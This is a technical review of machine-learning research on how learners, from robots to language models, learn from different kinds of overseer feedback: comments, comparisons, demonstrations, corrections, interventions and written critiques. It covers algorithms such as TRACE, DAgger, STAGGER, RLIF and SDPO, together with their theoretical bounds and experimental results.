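A hypothesis describes how the feedback arises as well as what the task is, so in principle it could include the overseer's misconceptions. A learner with the right hypothesis could then correct for the overseer's mistakes. However, "step 3 is wrong" and "step 3 is right, but the overseer thinks it is wrong" predict the same comments, so the learner could not distinguish them however many comments it received. It would need other evidence, such as a program that runs or a prediction that comes true.

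### Testing a comment before relying on it

Learners can also misread a sound comment. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) treats what a user wants as a set of hidden requirements, for example that a film must be a comedy and date from the 1990s. When a comment suggests a requirement, the paper's algorithm, TRACE, tests it by making several attempts that meet the suggested requirement and all those already adopted. If any reply contradicts these requirements, TRACE drops the suggestion. Otherwise, it adopts the suggestion and looks for the next one. The possible sequences of adopted requirements form the branches of a tree.

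The number of requirements to test in this search depends on what the comments contain. If they can only contradict a wrong guess, the number grows with H, the number of candidates. If they name a requirement that the attempt violated, it grows with K/p, where K is the number of real requirements and p is the chance of extracting a missing one from an informative comment. With 60 candidates, three real requirements and p = 1/2, the number is 60 in the first case and 6 in the second, ignoring constants.

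Li and colleagues tested this with Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden sequence of colours. With three positions and 20 colours, there were 60 candidates. TRACE tested 51 of them on average and won 74% of games when it could use only contradictions. When the feedback specified the requirements, TRACE tested 18 and won 99%.

When the researchers replaced half of TRACE's extracted requirements with false ones in a film recommendation task, its success rate fell from 90% to 60%. The success rate of a learner that adopted every requirement immediately fell from 23% to 8%. So testing requirements helps a good deal, but only if the learner can recognise a contradiction. When Li and colleagues replaced their rule-based contradiction detector with a language model, the share of runs in which the contradiction-only version found a suitable list at any point fell from 57% to 21%.

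Their proofs also assume that feedback never contradicts a set of requirements that still allows a best answer. An overseer with a fixed misconception would break this assumption by rejecting the same true requirement each time TRACE tested it.

### Why comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations

In the five-step example, a demonstration ends the search at once. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. The two results are compatible, despite appearing opposed, because the learners have different goals. Xu and colleagues' learner needs to find a good action, while Larian, Lin and colleagues' learner needs to identify what the overseer values so that it can also act well in new situations.

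Suppose there are ten possible behaviours, and the overseer ranks them from best to worst. A demonstration of the best one shows that it beats the other nine, which would take nine comparisons to establish. But repeating the demonstration adds nothing, and it leaves 362,880 possible orders for the other nine. With 22 well-chosen comparisons, the learner can work out the whole ranking. If the best behaviour later becomes impossible, perhaps because a door is locked, a learner that knows the ranking can choose the second best, while one that has seen only the demonstration has to guess.

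Larian and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a goal or contact with lava. If the overseer prefers behaviour A to behaviour B, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0,

where Φ(A) lists how much of each feature A contains, counting later moments less. Each inequality cuts away some of the possible weights, and the volume that remains measures how uncertain the learner still is. When each kind of feedback had a budget of five queries, demonstrations left the smallest volume because each one implies many inequalities. A comparison, a correction or a stop implies only one.

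With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest volume, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A comparison can relate any two behaviours, while demonstrations and corrections relate only behaviours that begin in the same situation, and a stop relates a behaviour only to a version of itself that ends early.

The proof lets comparisons range over everything possible in the environment, including behaviours the learner may never produce, such as excellent performances. It also assumes that the teacher knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. A comment-only overseer who compares a beginner's attempts has a much narrower range of behaviour to compare. The learner may still infer a good deal from these comparisons if good and bad behaviour share the same features, but they are not guaranteed to reveal more than a demonstration would.

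How much a comparison teaches also depends on which behaviours are compared. In a simulated grid world with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops taught the learner more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, while the two behaviours in a random pair rarely differed in whether they touched it.

Even unlimited feedback can leave gaps in what the learner knows if it all comes from one environment. For example, comparing a robot's behaviours in a house without stairs can't show how much the overseer would mind it falling down them. Larian and colleagues therefore developed a method that first chooses varied environments, then informative feedback within them. They tested it on 50 grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, and kept ten out of the teaching. On those ten, the learner had zero regret with every kind of feedback.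 Randomly chosen feedback with the same budget left considerable regret.

Whether feedback is informative enough depends on what the learner will use it for. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider every reward function consistent with the feedback and find the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across them. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the intended use.

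Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the overseer has demonstrated that A is the best of A, B and C. The uninformativeness is 0 for choosing among all three. If A is no longer available, the learner can do no better than toss a coin between B and C, with an expected loss of up to 0.5. If the overseer adds that B is better than C, the expected loss falls to 0. But the comparison does not show how much better B is. The difference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the safest estimate, 0.5, could be wrong by as much as 0.5.

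### Behaviour the learner never tries

A comment responds to something the learner has done, so behaviour the learner never produces gets no comment. A demonstration can introduce behaviour that the learner would never have tried. Metz and colleagues treat a demonstration as information about the entire space of possible behaviours.

A comment can apply beyond the attempt that prompted it. "The second line has too many syllables" also rules out many lines the poet hasn't written yet, but the poet still has to write one that works. Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave two language models feedback on travel plans for 50 requests. Qwen3-4B, a small model, identified all of the user's stated requirements in 84% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 86%. But only 16% of the small model's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's. The comments conveyed what the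 user wanted about equally well to both models, but did not make the weaker one capable of producing it.

Researchers use the term coverage for how much probability a starting model already gives to good answers. Coverage matters even in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training at all. The model writes N answers, and a scorer picks the best. If each answer has a probability p of being good, the chance of getting at least one good answer is

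1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. If its chance per attempt is one in a billion, the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is about one in a million, and a perfect scorer would make no difference.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage more carefully, using answers drawn from a reference source that includes good ones. It measures the share of these answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the source is. It proves that best-of-N sampling works if and only if this share is low. Making a model better at predicting text does not always improve coverage. In one of the paper's experiments, on a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall fit to its training data kept improving while its coverage sometimes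 got worse.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning with a simplified language model. If the starting model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of right-or-wrong verdicts needed grows roughly as 1/α. For an answer of N words with k options for each, a model that starts out guessing at random may need about k^N verdicts. With a verdict after each word, it needs only about N × k, the same pattern as in the five-step example. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better using only verdicts on complete answers.

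The quality of the starting model can matter as much as the kind of comment. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of five steps right. It will produce the whole solution about once in 32 attempts, so simple verdicts may be enough. If it has a 10% chance at each step, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, and comments on individual steps become very valuable. But if the model has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing the right option at one step, even an overseer who points to exactly that step may have to do so a million times, whereas supplying the right option once would be enough.

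The overseer may not have to read all of those attempts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that for a simple class of models, a learner with poor coverage can manage with a modest amount of feedback if it chooses informative attempts to ask about. It still has to generate a large number of attempts, which takes a lot of computing. If good answers turn up once in a million, the computer may have to write about a million answers, but people may need to judge only a small fraction of them.

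Experiments with real language models show the same dependence on the starting point. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models only when they produced a particular quotation. An unmodified Qwen3-8B, which was initially very unlikely to produce the quotation, never learned to. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model reached about 85% accuracy if it was first trained on the correct derivation, but stalled near 10% if it wasn't. An overseer who could only comment could not have supplied that derivation, because it is a demonstration.

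Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing behaviour more likely. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that trained models do better than the models they started from when both get only a few attempts, but that the original models often catch up when both get many. This evidence is weaker for questions with few possible answers, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right by accident.

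Good coverage at the start of training may also not last, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out. Best-of-N sampling always draws on the starting model, but in reinforcement learning the model making the attempts keeps changing. Deliberate exploration, which steers a model towards new and varied attempts, could help. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), it worked better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task, but it is still unclear whether it can take a model well beyond what it could already do.

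## What do corrections and interventions add, and what must the overseer be able to do?

An overseer who can do the task can show the learner behaviour it might never have found by itself. The simplest way is to record good work in advance, but when a learner trains only on recordings, its small mistakes build on one another. Corrections and takeovers can fix this, though they demand more of the overseer, who has to respond to whatever situation the learner has got into.

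### How small mistakes build up

Behaviour cloning, the standard way to learn from recordings, is supervised fine-tuning applied to sequences of actions. Suppose a careful driver records many hours of driving without ever leaving the lane, and a learner trained on these recordings drifts slightly to the right. The recordings contain no example of a car halfway out of its lane, so the learner is now more likely to make a second mistake and drift further.

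Long tasks suffer most. Imagine a learner that earns a point for every step it stays on course, goes wrong once in 10,000 steps and never recovers. In a task of 100 steps, it loses half a point on average. In a task of 1,000 steps, it loses about 48 points, nearly a hundred times as much, because it has ten times as many chances to go wrong and each mistake costs about ten times more. The classic bound on behaviour cloning has the same shape:

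J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ R × H × ε.

J is the average total reward, H is the number of steps, R is the highest possible total reward, and ε is how often the learner would act differently from the expert in situations the expert reaches. The sign ≲ means "at most, ignoring constant factors". If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the loss can grow with H².

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. With n recordings and a choice of |Π| possible policies, they prove that

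J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ R × log|Π| / n.

The length of the task now affects the loss only through R. The loss grows in proportion to H if every step earns a reward, and does not grow with H if the task is pass or fail. The improvement comes from treating each whole recording as one piece of evidence. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in 5% of runs has a 0.6% chance of agreeing with all of 100 recordings, whether each run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

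The new bound requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation, that one of the learner's possible policies match the expert exactly, and that the learner reuse what it learns from one step to the next. A learner that cannot see what the expert sees, like the one that copied the station clerk, does not meet the second condition. The H² growth can return if the learner has to learn a separate policy for each step or if the expert acts partly at random.

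### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, works as follows:

1. The learner trains on the examples it has, often a few recordings.
2. It attempts the task and ends up in situations of its own making.
3. For each of these situations, the expert says what they would have done.
4. The learner adds the answers to its examples, retrains on all of them and tries again.

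In the driving example, the expert can now say "steer left" for the car that has drifted right. The loss is then at most proportional to

μ × H × log|Π| / n,

where μ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can always steer back for the price of two points, μ is 2 and the loss grows with H. If the road runs along a cliff, μ may be as large as the total reward, and the loss can again grow with H².

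DAgger's expert must know how to recover from bad situations that they would never have got into themselves. A demonstrator may lack this ability because they can stay in situations they know.

Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that asks the expert questions can require fewer labelled runs than behaviour cloning. They nevertheless think that asking questions probably helps in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

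What corrections add depends partly on how one counts the expert's work. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single answers. If a run has 1,000 steps, a DAgger expert may have to answer 1,000 questions, many of them about nearly identical situations. Their algorithm, STAGGER, picks one situation at random from each run, queries the expert about it and updates the policy immediately. After N answers, its loss is at most proportional to μ × H × log|Π| / N, where μ is the most reward a single mistake can lose, H is the number of steps in a run and Π is the set of candidate policies. For the same amount of expert work, the bound for behaviour cloning is R × H × log|Π| / (C × N), where R is the total reward and C is the work an answer takes relative to recording one step. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. For example, if the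 total reward is 1,000 and a mistake lowers it by at most 10, questions are worthwhile as long as an answer takes much less work than recording 100 steps.

The theorem assumes, as before, that the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and that the learner can match the expert exactly. It gives an advantage only if mistakes are easy to recover from. In tests on four simulated movement tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several with half as many labelled situations. The experts were neural networks, which can output the right forces for a single moment of a fall, something few people could do.

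Li and Zhang also combine the two sources in a second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, which rules out every policy that disagrees with the recordings before it makes any queries. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone, and in an example they constructed, it needs much less labelling than either.

### When the expert makes slips

The case for questions becomes much stronger if the expert sometimes makes errors. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who takes the right action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise picks an action from some distribution of errors. The goal is for the learner to do as well as the expert would without the errors.

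If a learner has only recordings of the expert, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task, in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), where η is the expert's chance of slipping at each step and H is the number of steps. Suppose that any slip takes the expert off the right path for good, so the rest of the recording contains nothing about that path. With a slip rate of 5%, about one run in 170 gets through 100 steps without a slip, and about one in 28,500 gets through 200.

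Questions avoid this problem because the learner does the acting. A wrong answer spoils one example, but the run continues and later answers are still useful. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed then grows no faster than H². An earlier paper, *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), had found a similar exponential gap. Its algorithm asks only when the learner is unsure. It relies on the expert clearly favouring one action, but only in situations the expert would reach without slips.

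Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to several experts with different strengths, such as one chess player who is good at openings and another at endgames. No single expert has to play the whole game well. This could help when a task is too broad for any one overseer, provided someone can supply each part.

The H² guarantee assumes that the learner knows how often the expert slips and what the slips look like. If the learner doesn't know this, Sriraman and colleagues require the expert to be consistent apart from the slips, and the slips to be neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one action. In effect, the right answer must be more common than any particular wrong one. Under those conditions, the number of rounds does not depend on the task's length. An overseer who misunderstands the task violates these conditions by giving the same wrong answer every time.

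Sriraman and colleagues tested their method, NAIL, on two tasks. In the first, summing 31 numbers modulo 7, the expert was corrupted 20% of the time. In the second, solving school mathematics problems, the expert was a language model set to choose its words much more randomly than usual. NAIL did far better than behaviour cloning when the experts were noisy in these ways, and about as well when they were clean.

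### Learning by watching

An expert can help a learner without naming any actions. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) compares a learner that receives only rewards with one that has also watched an expert but has not seen which controls the expert used.

Their example works like a maze in which the learner chooses between two branches at each of 20 forks and comes out at one of about a million exits. One exit is slightly better than the rest. The learner gets a score only at an exit, and the scores vary randomly from visit to visit.

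With scores alone, the learner has to try a large share of the exits, many times each. The number of runs grows as 2^H/ε², where H is the depth of the maze and ε is the advantage of the best exit. If the learner has watched the expert go through once, it can press a button at each fork and check whether it has arrived where the expert did. If not, the other button was the right one. The learner finds the whole route after at most 20 wrong turns, without using the scores.

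The proof requires an expert who takes the best route, and the maze is an extreme case because no reward arrives before the end. The gap is between watching the expert and receiving only a final score, so it doesn't apply to every kind of comment. An overseer who could point out the first wrong turn in each run would teach the route just as quickly, as in the example with five reasoning steps, but would have to recognise a wrong turn before seeing where it leads. If the overseer can judge only the exits, the learner has a million of them to try.

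In most tasks, unlike in a maze, the learner rarely reaches exactly the same situations as the expert. Sun and colleagues therefore developed FAIL, which learns a policy for each time step in turn. It trains each policy against a second model, which learns to distinguish the resulting situations from the expert's. In two simulated reaching tasks that gave a reward only at the target, FAIL did much better than an existing method adapted to learn without the expert's actions. The two methods performed more similarly on longer tasks.

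### Taking over, and choosing when

DAgger's questions are hard to answer in fast tasks, because people struggle to say how they would have steered a car without feeling it respond. In a variant called HG-DAgger, for "human-gated", a person watches the learner, takes the controls when something goes wrong and hands them back afterwards. The learner then trains on what the person did during the takeovers. This spares the person most of the labelling, but the learner will also copy any clumsy driving.

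*RLIF* describes a way around this. The learner receives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to avoid interventions. For example, when a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the braking is a poor example of how to drive, but it shows that something went wrong earlier.

The researchers tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. The table gives the results for the weakest ones, on a scale where a strong reference expert scores 100.

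| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | RLIF with interventions at random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | about 10 | 64 | 29 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 12 | 19 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 25 | 75 |

These simulated experts each had a poor policy for choosing actions and a separate, often much better, estimate of how valuable an action was. When an expert's own action scored clearly higher on that estimate than the learner's, the expert intervened with a probability of about 95%. The experiment is unusually relevant to comment-only oversight because the experts could recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it.

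The results depend on that judgement. When the researchers made the estimate of value less accurate, the learner did worse. It also did much worse with random timing in two of the three tasks. In the hopping task, it still scored 75 with random timing, perhaps because it also had a small set of starting examples, though the scores varied widely.

A real person also used the method, steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse. After six rounds and about 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time. This operator could steer the arm, so only the simulations test an expert who performs badly.

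*RLIF* mentions an earlier navigation system by Kahn and colleagues that came closer to learning from stops alone. It learned to predict where a person would halt the robot and then avoided those places. But if the only reward is a −1 for each stop, a robot can avoid every penalty by standing still, unless the overseer also intervenes when it does nothing.

The timing of an intervention may also help a robot work out what a person wants. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Their method turns each correction into comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues used pairs of clips. It assumes that the person's path after the intervention is better than the one the robot had planned. It also assumes either that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before the intervention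 or that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

Wang and Fitzgerald tried to predict which point in a 40-by-60-centimetre area the person wanted the robot to reach, and when the person would intervene. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for finding the goal, while those from before it were good for predicting interventions. Using both kinds worked well for both predictions, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This suggests that a robot whose overseer can only say "stop" could learn to predict objections but would have more difficulty inferring the goal. Wang and Fitzgerald's participants did not have this limitation because they also supplied a better path.

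### "A bit to the left"

People can correct a robot by speaking, without steering it. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the robot's policy into two parts. One part chooses an instruction based on the scene, such as "pick up the bag", and the other turns the instruction into movements. When a person says "move a bit to the left", those words replace the robot's own instruction, and the robot acts on them immediately. Later, the first part retrains on what people said, so that it chooses the same instruction in similar situations. This is the same method as DAgger, except that the expert answers in sentences.

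The researchers tried it on three two-armed tasks: packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate. Live corrections raised the success rate from 15% to 50%. After retraining, the robot reached 45% without help.

The person giving corrections did not have to operate the robot, but other people had already done so. Operators described each skill into a microphone and then performed it by remote control. They also recorded skills for recovering from failures. If they saw the robot fail and wanted to tell it to adjust its gripper, they recorded that adjustment for the next round of training. A correction such as "a bit to the left" works because someone has already shown the robot how to respond to such words.

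Instructions can be even simpler. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the person says only whether a better action lies clockwise or anticlockwise of the one the robot chose, or that the action is already right. A neural network learns to predict these answers and adjusts later actions accordingly, so the person does not have to keep answering.

A direction is between a comment and a correction, because the overseer does not name the right action but must know which side of the learner's attempt it is on. If the correct angle is one of 180 whole degrees, a learner that is told the direction and always tries the middle of the remaining range needs at most eight attempts, compared with up to 180 if it is told only "wrong".

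The measured difference was smaller but still large. In a simulated billiards game, it took five times as many good-or-bad labels as directions to get the same speed-up, and directions did about as well as demonstrations. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, 350 to 500 directions were enough, while good-or-bad labels took about ten times as many. Only 50 to 100 demonstrations were needed, probably because walking towards the goal is easy to copy.

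Small adjustments help with some problems but not others. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and about 500 directions raised it to 82%. But in a new building with narrow corridors, the directions did not help. The success rate started at 68% and fell to 61% when the method could change the robot's course by any amount. A route-planning program with the same freedom reached 93%, so better actions existed, but they were too far from what the robot was already doing.

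In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) looked for similar limits in robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They sorted the failures of two such policies into four types. With about half of the instructions that led to failures, the robot misunderstood the request, for example by taking the wrong one of several bowls. With nearly a quarter, it picked the wrong object for some other reason, and with a few it abandoned the task after the first stage. With the remaining 22% to 23%, it had the right target and plan but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force.

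Their method can handle only this last type, and it leaves the policy itself unchanged. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds that push to the robot's movements. The researchers tested this on a real arm after moving its base. One sentence for each failing set of trials raised success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30 because the robot's problem there was planning.

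In simulation, the corrections rescued 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Some of these rescues may have been luck, since Kwon and colleagues did not test how often a second attempt succeeds without a correction. When they applied a push to all 50 attempts at a microwave task, it rescued five of nine failures but turned eight of 41 successes into failures.

A vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, watched the same videos and wrote the same kind of correction, but its corrections fixed none of the simulated failures in up to ten tries. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the people helped by judging how large the miss was and when it happened. Someone who cannot steer a robot might well have this skill of observation. But the researchers wrote all the human corrections themselves and knew the robot well.

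The robot in that study learns nothing from the sentence, so it needs a new one for each new problem. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds the learning step. A person draws a line on the camera image, marks a target or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft movement, and the robot's main policy refines it. The robot follows the draft closely at first, then gradually returns to its own policy. The policy is later retrained on the successful runs, as in DAgger. After two or three rounds on three tasks, one policy's average success rate rose by 15.5%, and the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60.

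Drawing a line is much easier than steering a robot arm in six dimensions, but the system still uses demonstrations. Zou and colleagues trained each main policy on 100 remote-controlled demonstrations per task, and the small model on 500 recordings of the robot moving about. They also kept only corrected runs that resembled an expert's in behaviour and length.

These methods reduce the skill needed to correct a robot, but they still build on the work of people or programs that could operate it. They provide little evidence about overseers who could not. The simulated overseers in *CueLearner* could do the tasks, and the researchers supplied its 500 human labels. The weak experts in *RLIF* are the closest to such overseers, but they are simulated and have a separate source of good judgement. A direct test would recruit people who cannot steer the robot and compare their corrections with those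 of trained operators.

The last column of the table considers an overseer with even less to offer, who can only say "stop" or "worse".

| Method | What the overseer must supply | What remains with only "stop" or "worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Complete recordings of good work | Nothing to copy |
| Learning by watching (Sun and colleagues) | A good performance, without the controls used | Nothing to watch, though "stop" at each wrong turn would solve the maze |
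| DAgger and STAGGER | The right action in situations the learner has reached | A sign that an action was bad, after which the learner must search for a better one |
| HG-DAgger | Good control during takeovers | A record of when things went wrong |
| *RLIF* | Well-timed interventions; control may be poor | The −1 reward, but no data from takeovers |
| Comparisons from timing (Wang and Fitzgerald) | The moment of intervention and a better path | Useful predictions of when people will object, with less evidence about the goal |
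| Spoken instructions (Shi and colleagues) | An instruction the robot can already carry out | A sign that the robot should choose another instruction |
| Directions (Schiavi and colleagues) | The side on which a better action lies | Good-or-bad labels, of which the learner needs five to ten times as many |
| One-sentence pushes (Kwon and colleagues) | Direction, rough size and timing | The time of the failure, but no push to apply |
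| Sketches and targets (Zou and colleagues) | A line, a point or a rough direction | A reason to try again, without guidance on where to go |

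## How do language models learn from written critiques?

A robot that hears only "stop" or "worse" has to find a better action by itself. A language model has to find a better answer too, but a written critique can guide its search. With the critique in front of it, the model may write the very answer that nobody could show it. Several methods from 2026 build on this possibility, and most of them follow the same steps:

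1. The learner answers a question.
2. An overseer, or a program or model in the overseer's place, criticises the answer.
3. The learner answers the question again with the critique in view.
4. Training makes the new answer more likely when the learner sees only the question.

The overseer objects to the faulty proof that there are infinitely many primes because the constructed number is not always prime. The learner repairs the proof by writing that the number has a prime factor outside the list. Training then treats the repaired proof as a demonstration for the original question, although the overseer wrote none of it. Step 4 matters because in ordinary use nobody criticises an answer before the model has given it.

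In step 3 the learner acts as its own teacher. This feedback-conditioned teacher is the same network with the same skills, but with the critique added to its input. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2022 work by Snell and colleagues, who gave a model extra text and trained the same model to respond as if it had that text. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues applied the idea to written feedback, using supervised fine-tuning on only the second answers that improved on the first.

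### Two ways to use the same critique

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, compare two methods. In the first, self-distillation, the learner gives several answers to a question x, receives a critique of each and answers again. For every new answer y, training changes the network in proportion to

(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

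R is the reward for the new answer, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the average reward of the original answers. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change that makes y more likely when the learner sees the question without the critique. If two of eight original answers were right, b is 0.25. A correct new answer then has a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one has −0.25 and becomes less likely.

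The more common method in reinforcement learning, comparing each answer with the average of its group, works badly here. If a critique is so good that all eight new answers are right, none beats the average, and the learner gains nothing from them. With a 95% success rate after critiques, this would happen for about two thirds of questions. Comparing the new answers with the original ones avoids the problem, because the difference disappears only when the learner no longer needs the critique.

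Self-distillation also introduces some statistical bias, because the new answers come from a model that has seen a critique and so are not typical of what the learner writes without one. An exact correction would multiply each training update by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Small differences at each word compound over a long answer. On competition mathematics, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142, which corresponds to a factor of more than 10^61. Training became unstable even when Song and colleagues capped the ratios, so they left out the correction and accepted the bias. The approach of Scheurer and colleagues is a special case of self-distillation that keeps the correct new answers and ignores the wrong ones, and it taught the learner less.

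The second method trains the learner to predict the overseer's critique word for word from the question and its own answer. It also uses ordinary reinforcement learning on both rounds of answers. Training maximises the total reward minus λ times the prediction error, where λ sets the weight given to prediction.

Song and colleagues suggest that predicting critiques may improve a learner's answers because rewards teach it little when it rarely succeeds. Every failed attempt still comes with a critique it can learn from. They prove that, in a simplified model early in training, predicting critiques changes parts of the network that rewards alone barely affect. They do not prove that the answers get better. After training, the learner can also criticise and revise its own work, although in their tests the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

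### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The learner in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained the learner with GRPO, a standard algorithm that uses only rewards and makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its group of answers.

They used three kinds of puzzle. In Knights and Knaves, the learner uses five people's statements about one another to work out which of them always lie. In Binary Matrix, it finds the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path it finds a route around obstacles. The mathematics tests were MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME24, the 30 questions from a harder American competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for the stories,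 which a language model marked out of 10. The learner could see a critique only when giving the answers in the column headed "Untrained, after a critique".

| Task | Untrained | Untrained, after a critique | Rewards only | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 11.9 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
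| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problem set | 37.6 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on the DeepMath problem set | 37.6 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME24, trained on DeepMath | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.20 | 5.84 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On the puzzles, critiques helped the learner abandon poor strategies it was stuck on. In Shortest Path, a learner trained on rewards alone kept answering "infeasible" for every grid, which is right whenever no route exists. A critique can point out that a particular move was allowed. Critiques had less room to help in Binary Matrix, where ordinary reinforcement learning on both rounds of answers already reached 95.0% on the first answer.

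In mathematics, the gains over rewards alone were 2 to 8 percentage points on MATH500 and less than one question out of 30 on AIME24. Song and colleagues attribute the contrast with the puzzles to how similar the training and test questions were. One generator produced all the puzzles of a given kind, so a lesson about one grid applies to the next. The mathematics tests came from different sources than the training problems, and a critique that corrects a sum in one problem may not help with another. After training on DAPO, the learner scored 54.8% or 56.7% on MATH500. The untrained model scored higher than that when it had a critique to read, so training had captured only part of the critiques' benefit.

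The details of the critiques also mattered, not just the verdicts. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with one sentence telling the learner whether its answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. This fits the formal result that telling a learner where its error is can help far more than telling it only whether its answer is correct.

But good critiques are not enough if training doesn't teach the model to apply their lessons in its first answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both rounds of Knights and Knaves raised accuracy to 63.6% after a critique but to only 35.2% before one, slightly below the accuracy reached by training without critiques. In that setting, whether the model had received full critiques or only verdicts made little difference to its first answers.

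### Marking the original answer word by word

Hübotter and colleagues manage without a second answer. In their method, SDPO, the feedback-conditioned teacher goes back over the learner's original answer. At every point it computes how likely each possible next word would be now that the feedback is in view. The credit for a word is

log [π(word | question, feedback, answer so far) / π(word | question, answer so far)].

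If the feedback lowers a word's probability from 60% to 15%, its credit is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely at that point. If the feedback makes no difference, the credit is 0.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies, "Don't include n." The teacher scores most of the answer well but marks down the end of the range, so a short comment about the whole function becomes precise feedback on one part of it. This takes little time because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one.

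Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and any correct solution the model had found in other attempts at the same problem. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 48.8% after SDPO and 41.2% after training with rewards alone. SDPO matched the final score of reward-only training with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat reward-only training when the researchers gave every word in an answer the same average credit, so the content of the feedback helped as well as the assignment of credit to particular words.

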